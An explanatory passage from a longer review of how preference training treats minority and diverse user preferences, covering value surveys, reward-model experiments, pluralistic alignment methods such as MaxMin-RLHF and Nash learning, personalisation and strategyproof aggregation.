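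They focused on two scales from research on world values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize individual autonomy. In every country, people's average choices clustered around the balanced point, but substantial numbers of people fell on all sides of it.

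The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts in their own words, and GPT-4o classified the replies. This is closer to everyday use than a poll. In English, the models' averages were almost always on the secular and self-expressive side of both scales. Only 41% of people had averages that matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both scales. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

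The 41% doesn't mean that 59% of people disliked the models' replies. The main analysis left out the occasions when someone picked the Llama reply, and a person with traditional tastes might pick it simply because it was well written. GPT-4o classified replies with known labels correctly only 80% to 91% of the time. The study first appeared in July 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

When a model independently wrote four replies to the same prompt, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases on average. If all prompts were alike, each reply would have about a 4% chance of expressing traditional values, and about 92% of pairs would contain no such reply. Raters comparing pairs for training would therefore have few chances to show a preference for traditional values.

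Zhang and colleagues tested this by trying to train models toward each end of the two scales with four methods, including DPO. None worked well with replies sampled in the usual way, even with PRISM's replies from 21 different models. They then asked a single model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and all four training methods improved. They used this technique to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 human comparisons from the same five countries.

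The reply that people with traditional values want is rarely among the options raters compare. This differs from the problem raised in the criticism of RLHF, where minority preferences are outvoted, and neither Borda count nor a representative panel can fix it. It could also perpetuate itself, since tuned models often write the replies that raters compare when the next model is trained.

More encouragingly, people may accept replies they wouldn't have ranked first. In *Hidden Consensus*, 20 Malaysians judged whether each of three replies to a prompt was acceptable. One example concerns the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For 79% of the 107 prompts, two or more replies were each accepted by at least two of their three judges. A method that keeps only the most accepted reply would discard the other accepted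 replies.

The figure mainly shows that participants were easy to satisfy. They accepted 65% of all replies, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies that a majority accepted. Their written reasons are better evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints. If users are generally this easy to satisfy, though, a model that always gives the most popular reply disappoints fewer of them than a forced choice suggests.

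### Median rater, median citizen or developer

The median citizen is the poorest match among the people a model might be serving. In all five countries that Zhang and colleagues studied, people's choices centred on balanced replies, while the models' English replies leaned to one side. In the older American polls, every model's opinions were also further from the public's than any demographic group's were.

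At least in 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's models leaned towards the opinions of an educated, liberal minority, but that group's views poorly describe the models' opinions as a whole. The tuned OpenAI model matched liberals less closely than the base model did, and on religion it was closest to conservatives. Secular and self-expressive values also overlap with American liberalism but are not the same.

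No one yet knows whether a commercial model's opinions match those of its median rater. Giving the raters and the finished model the same poll would test this, but developers rarely reveal who their raters are, let alone what they think. Ali and colleagues' experiment makes it likely that raters have some influence on a model's opinions. But models trained on GPT-4's preferences tilt toward American opinion, which shows that a similar lean can arise without human raters.

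The developer's policy probably explains much of what users see on political questions. PRISM participants gave lower scores to replies with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and lower scores still to outright refusals. If raters with these preferences had trained the models and chosen freely, such replies should have become rarer, but the models still gave them. PRISM gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good reply, whereas a company can instruct its raters to reward caution. A poll that doesn't allow neutral answers then measures whatever leaning the policy otherwise hides.

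Preference training can change a model's judgements, but in controlled comparisons using small models, changing the raters had an effect of a few hundredths of a point. The larger differences may have other sources. Imitation training produced most of the dialect gap that Ryan and colleagues found, and the narrow range of candidate replies limits what preference training can teach. For a commercial model, only the developer can measure how much each stage of training contributes, by running the same tests before and after it.

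## Preferences that few raters hold or recognise

A preference can disappear from a tuned model's answers even if raters never knowingly reject it. The developer may have hired no raters who hold it. The starting model may never have produced an answer that serves it, so raters had no chance to choose one. Or raters may see such an answer and mistake it for an error. In each case, users who hold the preference get unsuitable answers, but more training data would fix some of these failures and entrench others.

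### Outvoted, absent, unseen or misread

A majority outvoted the 20% of raters who wanted a two-sentence answer about the wine stain, and more labels would only confirm the result. Going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 cuts the standard error on that 20% from 4 percentage points to 0.4, so the reward model learns the gap of 1.39 points against the two-sentence answer more precisely. New kinds of prompt could help these raters more. If people who write curt messages also like curt replies, and the data contains enough curt messages, the reward model can learn to score short answers higher for those prompts.

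A speaker of Nigerian English might want help writing a message to her aunt in her own phrasing. If 2% of users speak her dialect and a developer draws 40 raters at random from all users, there is a 45% chance that none of the raters speaks it. With 400 raters, the chance falls to 0.03%. But developers don't recruit raters at random from their users, and if a team has no speaker of her dialect, collecting more labels from that team won't add one.

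If recruiting speakers of a minority dialect gives them 2% of the votes, they are still outvoted when every rater judges every request. But the dialect is visible in the prompt, so the developer can ask its speakers to judge the requests written in it, and the reward model can then learn different preferences for those requests. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) cites evidence that pooled labels agree better with White raters than with Black raters because typical teams include too few Black raters.

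A third user, an observant Jain, asks for a soup recipe. Many observant Jains eat no onions, garlic or root vegetables, and few soup recipes leave out all of them. Suppose the starting model writes a suitable recipe once in 1,000 attempts, and one rater in 50 wants one. About one pair in 500 will contain a suitable recipe, and about one comparison in 25,000 will show such a pair to a rater who wants one. Collecting ten times as much data would give ten times as many of these useful comparisons, but they would still make up the same share of the data.

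Even when a single rater supplies all the labels, a model can fail to learn that rater's preference if none of the replies on offer reflects it. In Zhang and colleagues' training experiments, GPT-4o labelled all the data, always trying to pick the reply closer to one chosen value. Models fine-tuned on ordinary replies beat the originals on that value about as often as chance would predict, while those fine-tuned on replies written to represent diverse values won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o also scored the results, so its errors could count as successes, but this was true for both kinds of replies.

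Zhang and colleagues found that raising the sampling temperature did not steadily increase the range of values in the replies. Even asking for diverse values probably wouldn't produce the Jain soup, so someone who knows about the practice would have to ask for such a recipe or write one.

The last case is a dating convention used by historians. By the calendar in use at the time, George Washington was born on 11 February 1731, because the English year began on 25 March. Historians often write 11 February 1731/2 to show both the old and modern years. A historian who asks for a chronology may want that form, but many raters would take the slash for a typing error. If 95 in 100 choose the version with a single year, that version scores ln 19, or about 2.9 points, higher. Adding more lay raters will not correct this, because they will repeat the mistake.

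A sentence of explanation might change those raters' minds, but it would have little effect on someone who simply dislikes long answers. Such information does affect judgements of whether text is offensive. In research that Fleisig and colleagues review, raters were less likely to call text in African-American English offensive when researchers told them that it was in that dialect or that its author was probably Black. In another study, people who knew how a community talked made better-informed judgements of tweets about gangs. When raters misread answers, a developer needs more knowledgeable raters or better instructions for its current ones.

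Removing one obstacle may expose another. A Jain rater cannot choose an onion-free soup recipe until the model writes one, and even then the other 49 raters may prefer recipes with onions. A fairer way of counting votes can help only when a preference is outvoted, because only then are there dissenting labels in the data, as there were from the low-income students in the Pell Grant example.

### How small departures add up

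A person can have a rare combination of preferences even when each preference is fairly common. Suppose that preferences about length, formality and level of detail are independent, and that 30% of people are in the minority on each. Only 2.7% of people (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) are then in the minority on all three. A model that follows the majority on each trait goes against all three of these people's preferences.

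Such a model misses on at least one trait for nearly two thirds of people:

| Traits on which the model misses | People, if traits are independent | People, if the same 30% are always in the minority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 70% |
| One | 44.1% | 0% |
| Two | 18.9% | 0% |
| All three | 2.7% | 30% |

The average is 0.9 misses per person in both columns, so correlation between tastes doesn't reduce the total number of misses in this example. When tastes are correlated, more people get a perfect match, but the misses fall on fewer people, and eleven times as many get a model that is wrong for them in every respect. Real tastes presumably fall between the two columns.

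Optimisation makes the combination even rarer. A 70 to 30 split gives a score gap of 0.85 points. If the reward model adds up the gaps, an answer with all three minority traits scores 2.54 points below one with all three majority traits. If the starting model writes all eight combinations equally often, then at λ = 0.5 the combination that 2.7% of people want falls from 12.5% of the output to 0.4%.

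The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that a model may be "fundamentally unsuitable" for people who consistently differ from the majority, but it doesn't measure this. The paper also expresses doubt that the average user exists, but in this example 34.3% of people match the majority on everything, a larger share than for any other combination of preferences.

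Recruitment can add to the problem, because a random team of 40 raters has about a one in three chance of including nobody from the 2.7%. Their absence would matter if their preferences interacted. For example, if they liked informal language only in short answers, no other rater would reveal that exception. If their preferences were simply additive, other raters would still represent each one separately.

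### Experiments on minority judgements

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, built a small controlled test of what pooling does. They simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group favoured short answers of 20 to 35 words, another wanted 60 to 90 words of detail, and the third wanted formal, technical answers of 40 to 60 words. Raters within a group were 80% to 85% consistent. The 971 comparisons covered 20 prompts. The researchers fitted reward models to three quarters of the raters and tested them on the rest:

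| Group, as the paper labels it | Accuracy of one pooled reward model | Accuracy of separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Minority | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Other minority | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |

Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that majority preferences dominate the pooled model. Their design doesn't support this well, because the three groups were the same size. The "majority" may be the largest cluster that an algorithm found in the data, but the paper gives no cluster sizes. If the pooled model had learned mainly one group's preferences, it should have predicted that group's choices much more than 56% of the time. Its overall accuracy was slightly below chance, which looks more like opposing preferences cancelling out than one group's preferences dominating.

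Training a separate model for each cluster did reveal a pattern that pooling had hidden. But the test set contained only about 240 comparisons, or 80 per group if they divided evenly, so chance alone could move each group's figure by ten points. Gopinadh and colleagues also did not train a language model on any of the scores, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about a chatbot's answers.

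*PAFO* (2026) provides a clearer example of a conflict between groups. A reward model trained on everyone's data had learned the majority's bias. Further training on minority users' data alone raised its accuracy for the minority, which shows that it could learn their preferences, but lowered its accuracy for the majority.

A reply can also lose even when most judges accept it. In *Hidden Consensus*, the study in which Malaysians judged whether replies were acceptable, one prompt concerned a village proverb. All three judges accepted a reply with practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult. A rule that keeps only the most accepted reply discards the explanation. Across the study, at least two judges accepted the third reply on 73 of the 107 prompts, but it came first on only 14.

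*Hidden Consensus* also reports that choosing a single winner changed which replies seemed most popular. The first reply won on 57 prompts and the second on 36, even though judges accepted the second slightly more often overall (220 times against 212). Tie-breaking may partly explain this reversal, because 44 prompts had no unique winner.

The discarded replies had majority support, so they were not minority preferences in the usual sense. A reward model would score them somewhat lower rather than discard them, and optimisation could then make them rare. The researchers trained no reward model, so they could not observe this. Their argument about forced choice is more persuasive. A rater who finds two replies equally acceptable still has to pick one, so the data records a preference the rater doesn't have. Using more raters, or more varied ones, would not remove that problem.

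Earlier research tried to recover minority judgements by predicting them. Fleisig and colleagues worked on detecting offensive text, where a majority vote can hide the opinion of the people a statement targets. One part of their system predicted which group a text was about. Another used each rater's demographic details and answers to a short survey to predict how offensive that rater would find the text, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very). The system then predicted the ratings of raters in the targeted group.

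Information about the raters cut the average error in predicting individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.69, and in predicting the average rating among members of a targeted group from 0.76 to 0.59. Much of the disagreement was therefore systematic. Raters' race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem together predicted ratings about as well as a full set of demographic details.

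The system was less dependable in the most important cases, those where members of the targeted group did find a text offensive. Its error there was still 0.80, and it named exactly the right groups in only 58% of the 100 examples the researchers checked. Fleisig and colleagues warn that such predictions are no substitute for recruiting the people concerned. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) takes the same general approach and reports that grouping raters by how often they agree works better than either a majority vote or a separate model for each rater.

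### Stating the preference in the prompt

A user can avoid many of these failures by stating their preference. The historian can request both years, and the Jain user can list the ingredients to avoid. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that models often have the relevant knowledge even when their default replies don't show it. But this works only if the model follows the instruction, and that depends partly on whether the reward model used in training recognises answers that follow such instructions.

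Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether 24 reward models, including general language models acting as judges, could pick the reply that suited a given request. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four replies that differed in traits such as length, formality and technical detail, then wrote a request to suit each reply. In a task about the meaning of "armed robbery", for example, one request called for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation that would suit teenagers at a safety workshop. The best model picked the matching reply 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

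Rewording a request also changed how reward models ranked the replies. Zhou and Li paraphrased each request twice, intending to keep the preference the same. The best specialised reward model ranked the four replies in the same order for all three wordings only 58% of the time. A much larger general model, equally good at picking the right reply, did so 16% of the time. Because language models wrote both the requests and the replies, people might not always agree about which reply fits best. The researchers checked a random fifth of the tasks by hand.

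Even a long description of a user doesn't let reward models reliably predict which replies that user would prefer. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) created 288 imaginary users by combining real survey respondents' values with preferences for traits such as brevity and warmth. Six reward models and language-model judges had to choose the reply that each user would prefer. The best one was right 42% of the time without any information about the user (guessing would give 50%) and about 75% of the time with a full profile of some 200 statements about values and four about style.

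Accuracy exceeded 99% when the profile contained only the relevant lines. That result is not very informative, because Ghate and colleagues had kept only conversations in which a strong model, GPT-4.1, chose perfectly from those lines. But the difficulty of finding the right line among 200 suggests that a short, specific request will often work better than a long account of who the user is.

The models also favoured style over values, by about 33 points, when one reply suited the user's values, the other suited the user's preferred style, and the instructions did not say which mattered more. This bias persisted when the profile had only four statements of each kind, so the length of the list of values doesn't explain it. A religious user who likes short answers might therefore get a short answer that reflects secular values.

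Naming a group seems to be less effective than describing a preference. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) put demographic descriptions such as "I was born as a female" before survey questions and found almost no statistically significant effect on reward models' opinions. This is not necessarily a fault, because members of a group disagree with one another and many would not want a model to guess their opinions from a label.

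These experiments tested reward models, which choose between replies, and a chatbot may be better or worse at following an instruction than a reward model is at recognising when a reply follows it. There is some reason to doubt that chatbots will follow such instructions well, because the models in Abdulhai and colleagues' study still substantially altered the style of students' essays when told to make only minimal edits.

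The tests also don't show what happens with a preference missing from the training data, because Zhou and Li did not check whether their reward models had been trained on similar ones. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that fixed reward models become less accurate for new raters whose preferences are unlike any in training, and that only retraining on new data can restore their performance. The failures in Zhang and colleagues' training experiments support part of this. But a reward model may handle a rare preference that resembles common ones. For example, a request for exactly three sentences is unusual, but raters have probably rewarded many other answers for keeping to a requested length.

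### Rare preferences that a model should not serve

Some preferences deserve to lose, such as wanting help to harm other people or wanting a model to confirm a false belief. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* therefore limits the personalisation it proposes. Users could choose style, tone, length, format and technical level, but models would adapt to them on value-laden topics only with safeguards. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of other people would stay the same for everyone.

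Prompts can change how far a model endorses restrictions on human rights. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared neutral prompts with prompts that favoured either government power or individual rights. Some models, such as Gemma 3 27B, changed their endorsement in all the languages compared (English, Romanian and Chinese), while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted in some languages but not others. A model that follows every unusual request would score well on steerability but would also be easy to turn against other people, so a high score is not always desirable.

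The historian's date, 1731/2, shows why the boundary between accuracy and format is hard to apply. The date looks inaccurate to a lay rater, and accuracy should not depend on users' preferences, but the notation is a matter of format. Lay raters are still right to be suspicious in general. Suppose that nine in ten apparent errors in a model's answers are real, and the tenth is an expert's convention. Raters who mark them all down improve the model for most people but make it less useful to experts. Rewarding every apparent error that might be a convention would be worse. Expert raters can tell errors from conventions, at least in fields where the developer knows it needs them.

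### Whether the base model did any better

Models may have served minorities no better before preference training. This training helped speakers of all three English dialects in Ryan and colleagues' test, but it moved OpenAI's model further from the views of every political group in Santurkar and colleagues' polls. So its effect on users depends on whether they need a task done or want a view represented.

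The bias may also enter during imitation training, before reinforcement learning begins. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that models tend to overfit to majority behaviour at this stage. The KL penalty then keeps the tuned model close to a starting point that already fits minority preferences poorly. If so, comparing models only before and after reinforcement learning would understate how much training harms a minority, because some of the harm would have happened earlier.

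Tuning can make a model's default answers worse for some users while making the model more likely to follow their explicit requests. In the stain example, if the starting model gives the short answer half the time, a tuned model at λ = 0.5 gives it only 6% of the time. Suppose that when a user explicitly asks for two sentences, the starting model complies 60% of the time and the tuned model 95% (both invented figures). A user who likes short answers is then better off with the tuned model only if they state that preference in more than about 56% of their prompts. Someone who doesn't know that a suitable answer exists can't ask for it, so they get it only 6% of the time.

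## Methods that keep disagreement instead of averaging it

Researchers have also tried changing the training so that users get suitable answers without having to ask for them. Some change what the reward model records about an answer, while others change how they choose the winning answer during training or how many reward models they use. A few projects ask the public to help write the rules.

### A range of scores for each answer

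Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell's remedy for hidden context is distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version it outputs an average score μ and a spread σ. Siththaranjan and colleagues then take the chance that a rater prefers *a* to *b* to be

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Training looks for the averages and spreads that make the recorded choices most probable. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores, so the range need not be bell-shaped.

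Estimating the spread requires comparisons across many pairs of answers, because a single pair determines only the fraction inside Φ. An 80 to 20 split, for example, puts that fraction at 0.84, which could mean a small gap with little disagreement or a large gap with a lot. In the simulation described earlier, options above 0.8 were worth double to half of the raters and nothing to the rest. Such an option wins half the time against a rival worth 0.1 and also against one worth 0.7. No single score fits both results, because it would have to equal both rivals' scores. A wide range comes much closer, and the method did give these options wide ranges.

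The method also produces a figure for a whole dataset, r², which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. The rest comes from hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness:

| Training data | r², bell-curve version | r², list version |
|---|---|---|
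| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the two kinds of judgement lowered r² in both versions, although the model had no information about which instruction applied to which pair. But r² was 0.53 both for the bell-curve version on the mixture and for the list version on harmlessness alone, so a developer can't read such a value as a sign of conflict without a comparison on similar data. The conflict here was between two sets of instructions, which is probably easier to detect than differences of taste among people who follow the same instructions.

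A developer still has to decide how to use the ranges. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried scoring each answer near the bottom of its range, at the 1st percentile. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful replies, an ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of data preferred the harmful reply to the safe one 25.1% of the time. The list version did so 32.1% of the time without this rule and 13.4% with it. On harmless prompts, the list version picked the more helpful answer 66.2% of the time with or without the rule, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

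For matters of taste, the same caution would make answers even blander. Suppose one answer has an average score of 1 with a spread of 1, and a duller one has an average of 0 with a spread of 0.2. Their scores at the 1st percentile are −1.33 and −0.47, so the duller answer wins. Scoring this way protects people who would hate an answer without helping those who would love it.

### Choosing by head-to-head wins

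Nash learning from human feedback replaces the single score with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how often raters would choose each. This model can represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats more than half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, without the KL penalty, this mix is the outcome of a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which picks the winner at random with carefully chosen probabilities.

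Suppose each answer in the cycle beats the next by two to one. A model that always gives A loses two thirds of its comparisons with a model that always gives C. A model that splits its replies evenly between A and B does better, but a rival that always gives A still beats it 58% of the time. If the model instead gives each answer a third of the time, a rival that always gives A ties when the model gives A, wins two thirds of comparisons with B and wins one third with C, which averages to exactly half. The same holds for rivals that always give B or C, so no rival can average more than half.

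Maura-Rivero and colleagues checked this by training Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons. The lottery method gave each of three colours about 33% of the time. RLHF gave the same colour every time, though raters had no reason to favour it. With the five colour-rankers from earlier, the lottery method almost always chose blue, whether or not green was available, while RLHF switched to red once green was added.

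The shares in the mix depend on the sizes of the majorities, so an even three-way split only resembles proportional representation. Suppose 40% of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another 40% rank them C, A, B, and 20% rank them B, C, A. The majorities still form a cycle, in which A beats B by 80 to 20, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The mix that no rival beats is 20% A, 20% B and 60% C, although equally many raters rank A and C first.

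Outside a cycle, the method usually doesn't mix answers. If one answer beats every other and there is no KL penalty, the method always gives that answer, so the users who wanted two sentences about the stain never get them. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard following the majority as an advantage over RLHF. It addresses the complaint that RLHF can ignore a majority, but not the complaint about minorities. In the colour example, Nash learning replaces red with blue, which two people in five rank last. Gölz and colleagues offer a better argument for Nash learning, having proved that it has a stronger worst-case guarantee for average utility.

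### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* trains the language model to better serve whichever group it currently serves worst. To form the groups, it starts with a chosen number of reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, refits each reward model to its assigned raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Each reinforcement learning step then finds the group whose reward model gives the current output the lowest average score and adjusts the language model to raise that score.

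In the stain example, say each group gets 1 from its favourite answer and 0 from the other. If the model gives the numbered steps with probability p, the two groups average p and 1 − p. The lower of these is highest when p is one half. The model then pleases 50 users in 100, compared with 80 if it always gives the steps and 68 if it matches the raters' split. It would still split its answers evenly if only one user in a thousand wanted two sentences. The rule looks much better when a compromise exists. If both groups valued a two-sentence summary followed by the steps at 0.7, the rule would choose that every time.

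The impossibility theorem in *MaxMin-RLHF* concerns the gap between what a group gets from a model trained on a single reward and what it would get from a model trained for that group alone. Under the paper's assumptions, the gap is at least a constant times

ε × (1 − η),

where ε measures how far the group's preferences differ from everyone else's and η is the group's share of raters. Size matters less in this bound than one might expect. Shrinking a group from 20% of raters to 1% raises 1 − η from 0.80 to 0.99, an increase of only 24%, while doubling ε doubles the bound.

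Although the paper claims elsewhere that training ignores minorities completely, the theorem shows only that a single reward leaves a distinctive group short of its own ideal. Any single model leaves somebody short by that standard. *MaxMin-RLHF* also ends with one shared model, so it can change how the shortfall is divided but can't eliminate it.

Finding the worst-off group is also difficult, because comparisons reveal only differences between scores. If both of the minority's scores in the stain example are one point higher, its average becomes 2 − p, so the majority is never better off than the minority and the rule gives the steps every time. The same choices by the same raters can therefore lead to the steps half the time or every time, depending on where the developer sets each group's zero.

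The small experiment in *MaxMin-RLHF* used simulated raters whose preferences didn't really conflict. Of these raters, 80% wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and didn't care about length, while 20% wanted short reviews and didn't care about sentiment. A GPT-2 model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews that ran long. The one trained with the paper's method wrote short positive reviews, which satisfied both groups.

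In the larger experiment, GPT-4 played raters from groups with different tastes. A single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70.4% of the time when the groups were equal in size. This fell to 48.8%, about the level of guessing, when the first group was twice as large, and to 42% at ten to one. The researchers then trained Tulu2-7B, an open model, and had GPT-4 judge how often its replies suited the second group better than the original model's did:

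| Pair of groups | *MaxMin-RLHF* | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Pair 2 | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Pair 3 | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The raters used for *MaxMin-RLHF* appear to have been evenly divided, so the middle column is a fairer comparison than the last, although the contrast with the last is more striking. The advantage over the middle column is between 2 and 8 points, but with only 50 test prompts, chance could easily move a figure by 7 points.

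### Groups too small to have their own reward model

A separate reward model for a small group has little data to learn from. If a group supplies 1% of the comparisons, the error in estimating its preferences is in theory about ten times what it would be with the whole dataset, because such errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that *MaxMin-RLHF* served a minority poorly in a film-review task when the minority made up less than about a fifth of the data.

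Their method learns a set of traits from everybody's comparisons, such as brevity or correctness, then gives each group its own weights on them. A minority that likes short, positive reviews can then borrow what the majority's data reveals about shortness. Training still favours the worst-off group. The scores below show how well the finished models satisfied the minority:

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, *MaxMin-RLHF* | Reviews, shared traits | Maths, *MaxMin-RLHF* | Maths, shared traits |
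|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

The same kind of training scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths when it used the true preferences instead of estimates. Sharing traits clearly helped the smallest groups, but *MaxMin-RLHF* did better on maths when the minority's share was 15% or 20%, presumably because groups of that size had enough data of their own. Its maths score also fell from 0.239 to 0.137 when the minority's share rose from 1% to 5%, which is hard to explain except by chance in training.

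Mukherjee and colleagues simulated the preferences, assumed that they knew which group each rater belonged to, and designed both tasks so that the groups' preferences partly overlapped. On maths, for example, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority liked them brief and the minority liked long, step-by-step explanations. A group whose preference resembles nobody else's would gain much less. The historians who write 1731/2 want accuracy, as other users do, but the other users' comparisons contain nothing that would teach a model the notation.

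### A reward model for each user

Sorting people into groups still averages within each group. Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, adapts to each individual without training a separate model for each one. An encoder network takes a few of a user's past comparisons and produces a short list of numbers describing that user, with a measure of how uncertain that description is. The reward model takes these numbers along with the prompt and the answer, so it can score the same answer differently for two people.

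A few comparisons can be enough to identify a user's minority preference. Suppose 20% of users like short answers, and everyone follows their own taste in 90% of choices. A user who picks the shorter answer once has a 69% chance of being in the minority. After two such picks in a row the chance is 95%, and after three it is 99.5%. For a preference that one person in a thousand holds, three picks only bring the chance to 42%, and four to 87%. This works only if the training data included people with the preference and the comparisons touch on it. Choices between answers about stain removal, for example, won't reveal that a user doesn't eat onions.

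*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* surveys other ways to do this. A developer can add a small set of parameters to the model for each user, split the reward into a shared part and a personal part, or put notes about the user into the prompt. Notes need no training or extra parameters, but the developer has to condense long histories. The paper also argues that notes change a model's surface behaviour more easily than its reasoning. It reports gains of 15% to 30% over unpersonalised models on LaMP, a benchmark with tasks such as predicting how a person would tag a film or title an article. Those tasks have a recorded answer, whereas a request for advice does not.

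The paper also says that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off, but this holds only if the system never mistakes one kind of user for the other. In the stain example, a system that identifies each user's taste correctly 90% of the time pleases 90 users in 100, up from 80, but eight people who wanted the steps now get two sentences. If its accuracy fell below 80%, it would please fewer people than a model that gave everyone the steps. A system may not reach 80%, since the best model in Ghate and colleagues' test was wrong a quarter of the time even with a full profile.

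### Asking the public about the rules

Some projects have people vote on general principles instead of on answers. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The voting software, Polis, groups participants by how they vote and identifies statements with support across the groups. The organisers turned those statements into a constitution, the list of principles used in Constitutional AI, and trained a model on it.

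About half of the ideas in the public's version overlapped with Anthropic's own. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public's version showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's version across nine categories, such as age and disability. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle informed by the exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, on being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities.

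OpenAI reported a similar exercise in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people in various countries how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out the behaviour it wants. Participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some but not all of the changes their views suggested.

Both exercises gave outsiders some influence, but they did not preserve disagreement. Anthropic's project kept statements with broad support and dropped those that divided the two main groups of voters, so a principle that mattered greatly to one group and annoyed the other had little chance of being kept. In both cases the company also decided how to use the result. And a vote on principles can't settle much about style, since few people would think to propose a rule about how many steps an answer about removing wine stains should have.

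### Raters who misreport

All of these methods treat raters' choices as honest, although Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport. Among the five raters ranking colours, honest choices put red ahead of blue by 7 points to 6. If one of the three who prefer blue still ranks it first but pretends to prefer green to red, red drops to 6 and ties with blue. If two of them do this, blue wins by 6 to 5.

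Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study methods that learn each rater's preferences separately. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* is not strategyproof, and neither is an earlier method that maximises average utility using cautious estimates.

Their example for the second method has two raters and two answers. The first rater values only detail and the second only warmth. Answer *a* has half a unit of each, and answer *b* has three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. If both raters are honest, *a* has a total value of 1 and *b* has 0.75, so *a* wins and the first rater gets 0.5. If the first rater instead chooses as if they disliked warmth as much as they like detail, the total value of *a* appears to fall to 0.5, so *b* wins and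 the first rater gets 0.75.

In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group by pretending to have a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including that rater, cares about. The rater would need to understand how training will use the data. A contractor comparing answers about laundry has little reason to try this, but an organised group voting in an open public process or rating a chatbot's political answers has a stronger motive.

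A method is strategyproof if raters cannot gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility, where k is the number of raters. With 40 raters, as at OpenAI in 2022, that is 2.5%. The proof uses a theorem from voting theory that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or only ever choose between two fixed options. Suppose the method follows one rater, who values *x* at 1 and *y* at just under 1, while the other 39 value *x* at 0 and *y* at 1. The method picks *x*, which has an average utility of 1/40, although *y* has an average of almost 1.

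They get around this result by deliberately taking a median. In the earlier example, five raters' ideal replies were 20, 20, 60, 150 and 300 words long. If the last rater claims to want 3,000 words, the average jumps from 110 to 650, but the median stays at 60. That rater can move the median only by claiming an ideal below 60, which would lower it further from the 300 words they want.

The method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, applies this idea to the weights that raters put on the features of an answer:

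1. Estimate each rater's weights from his or her own comparisons, along with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights. The margins of error give a range of possible medians.
3. Score each possible language model by the least favourable medians in that range, and choose the model with the best score.

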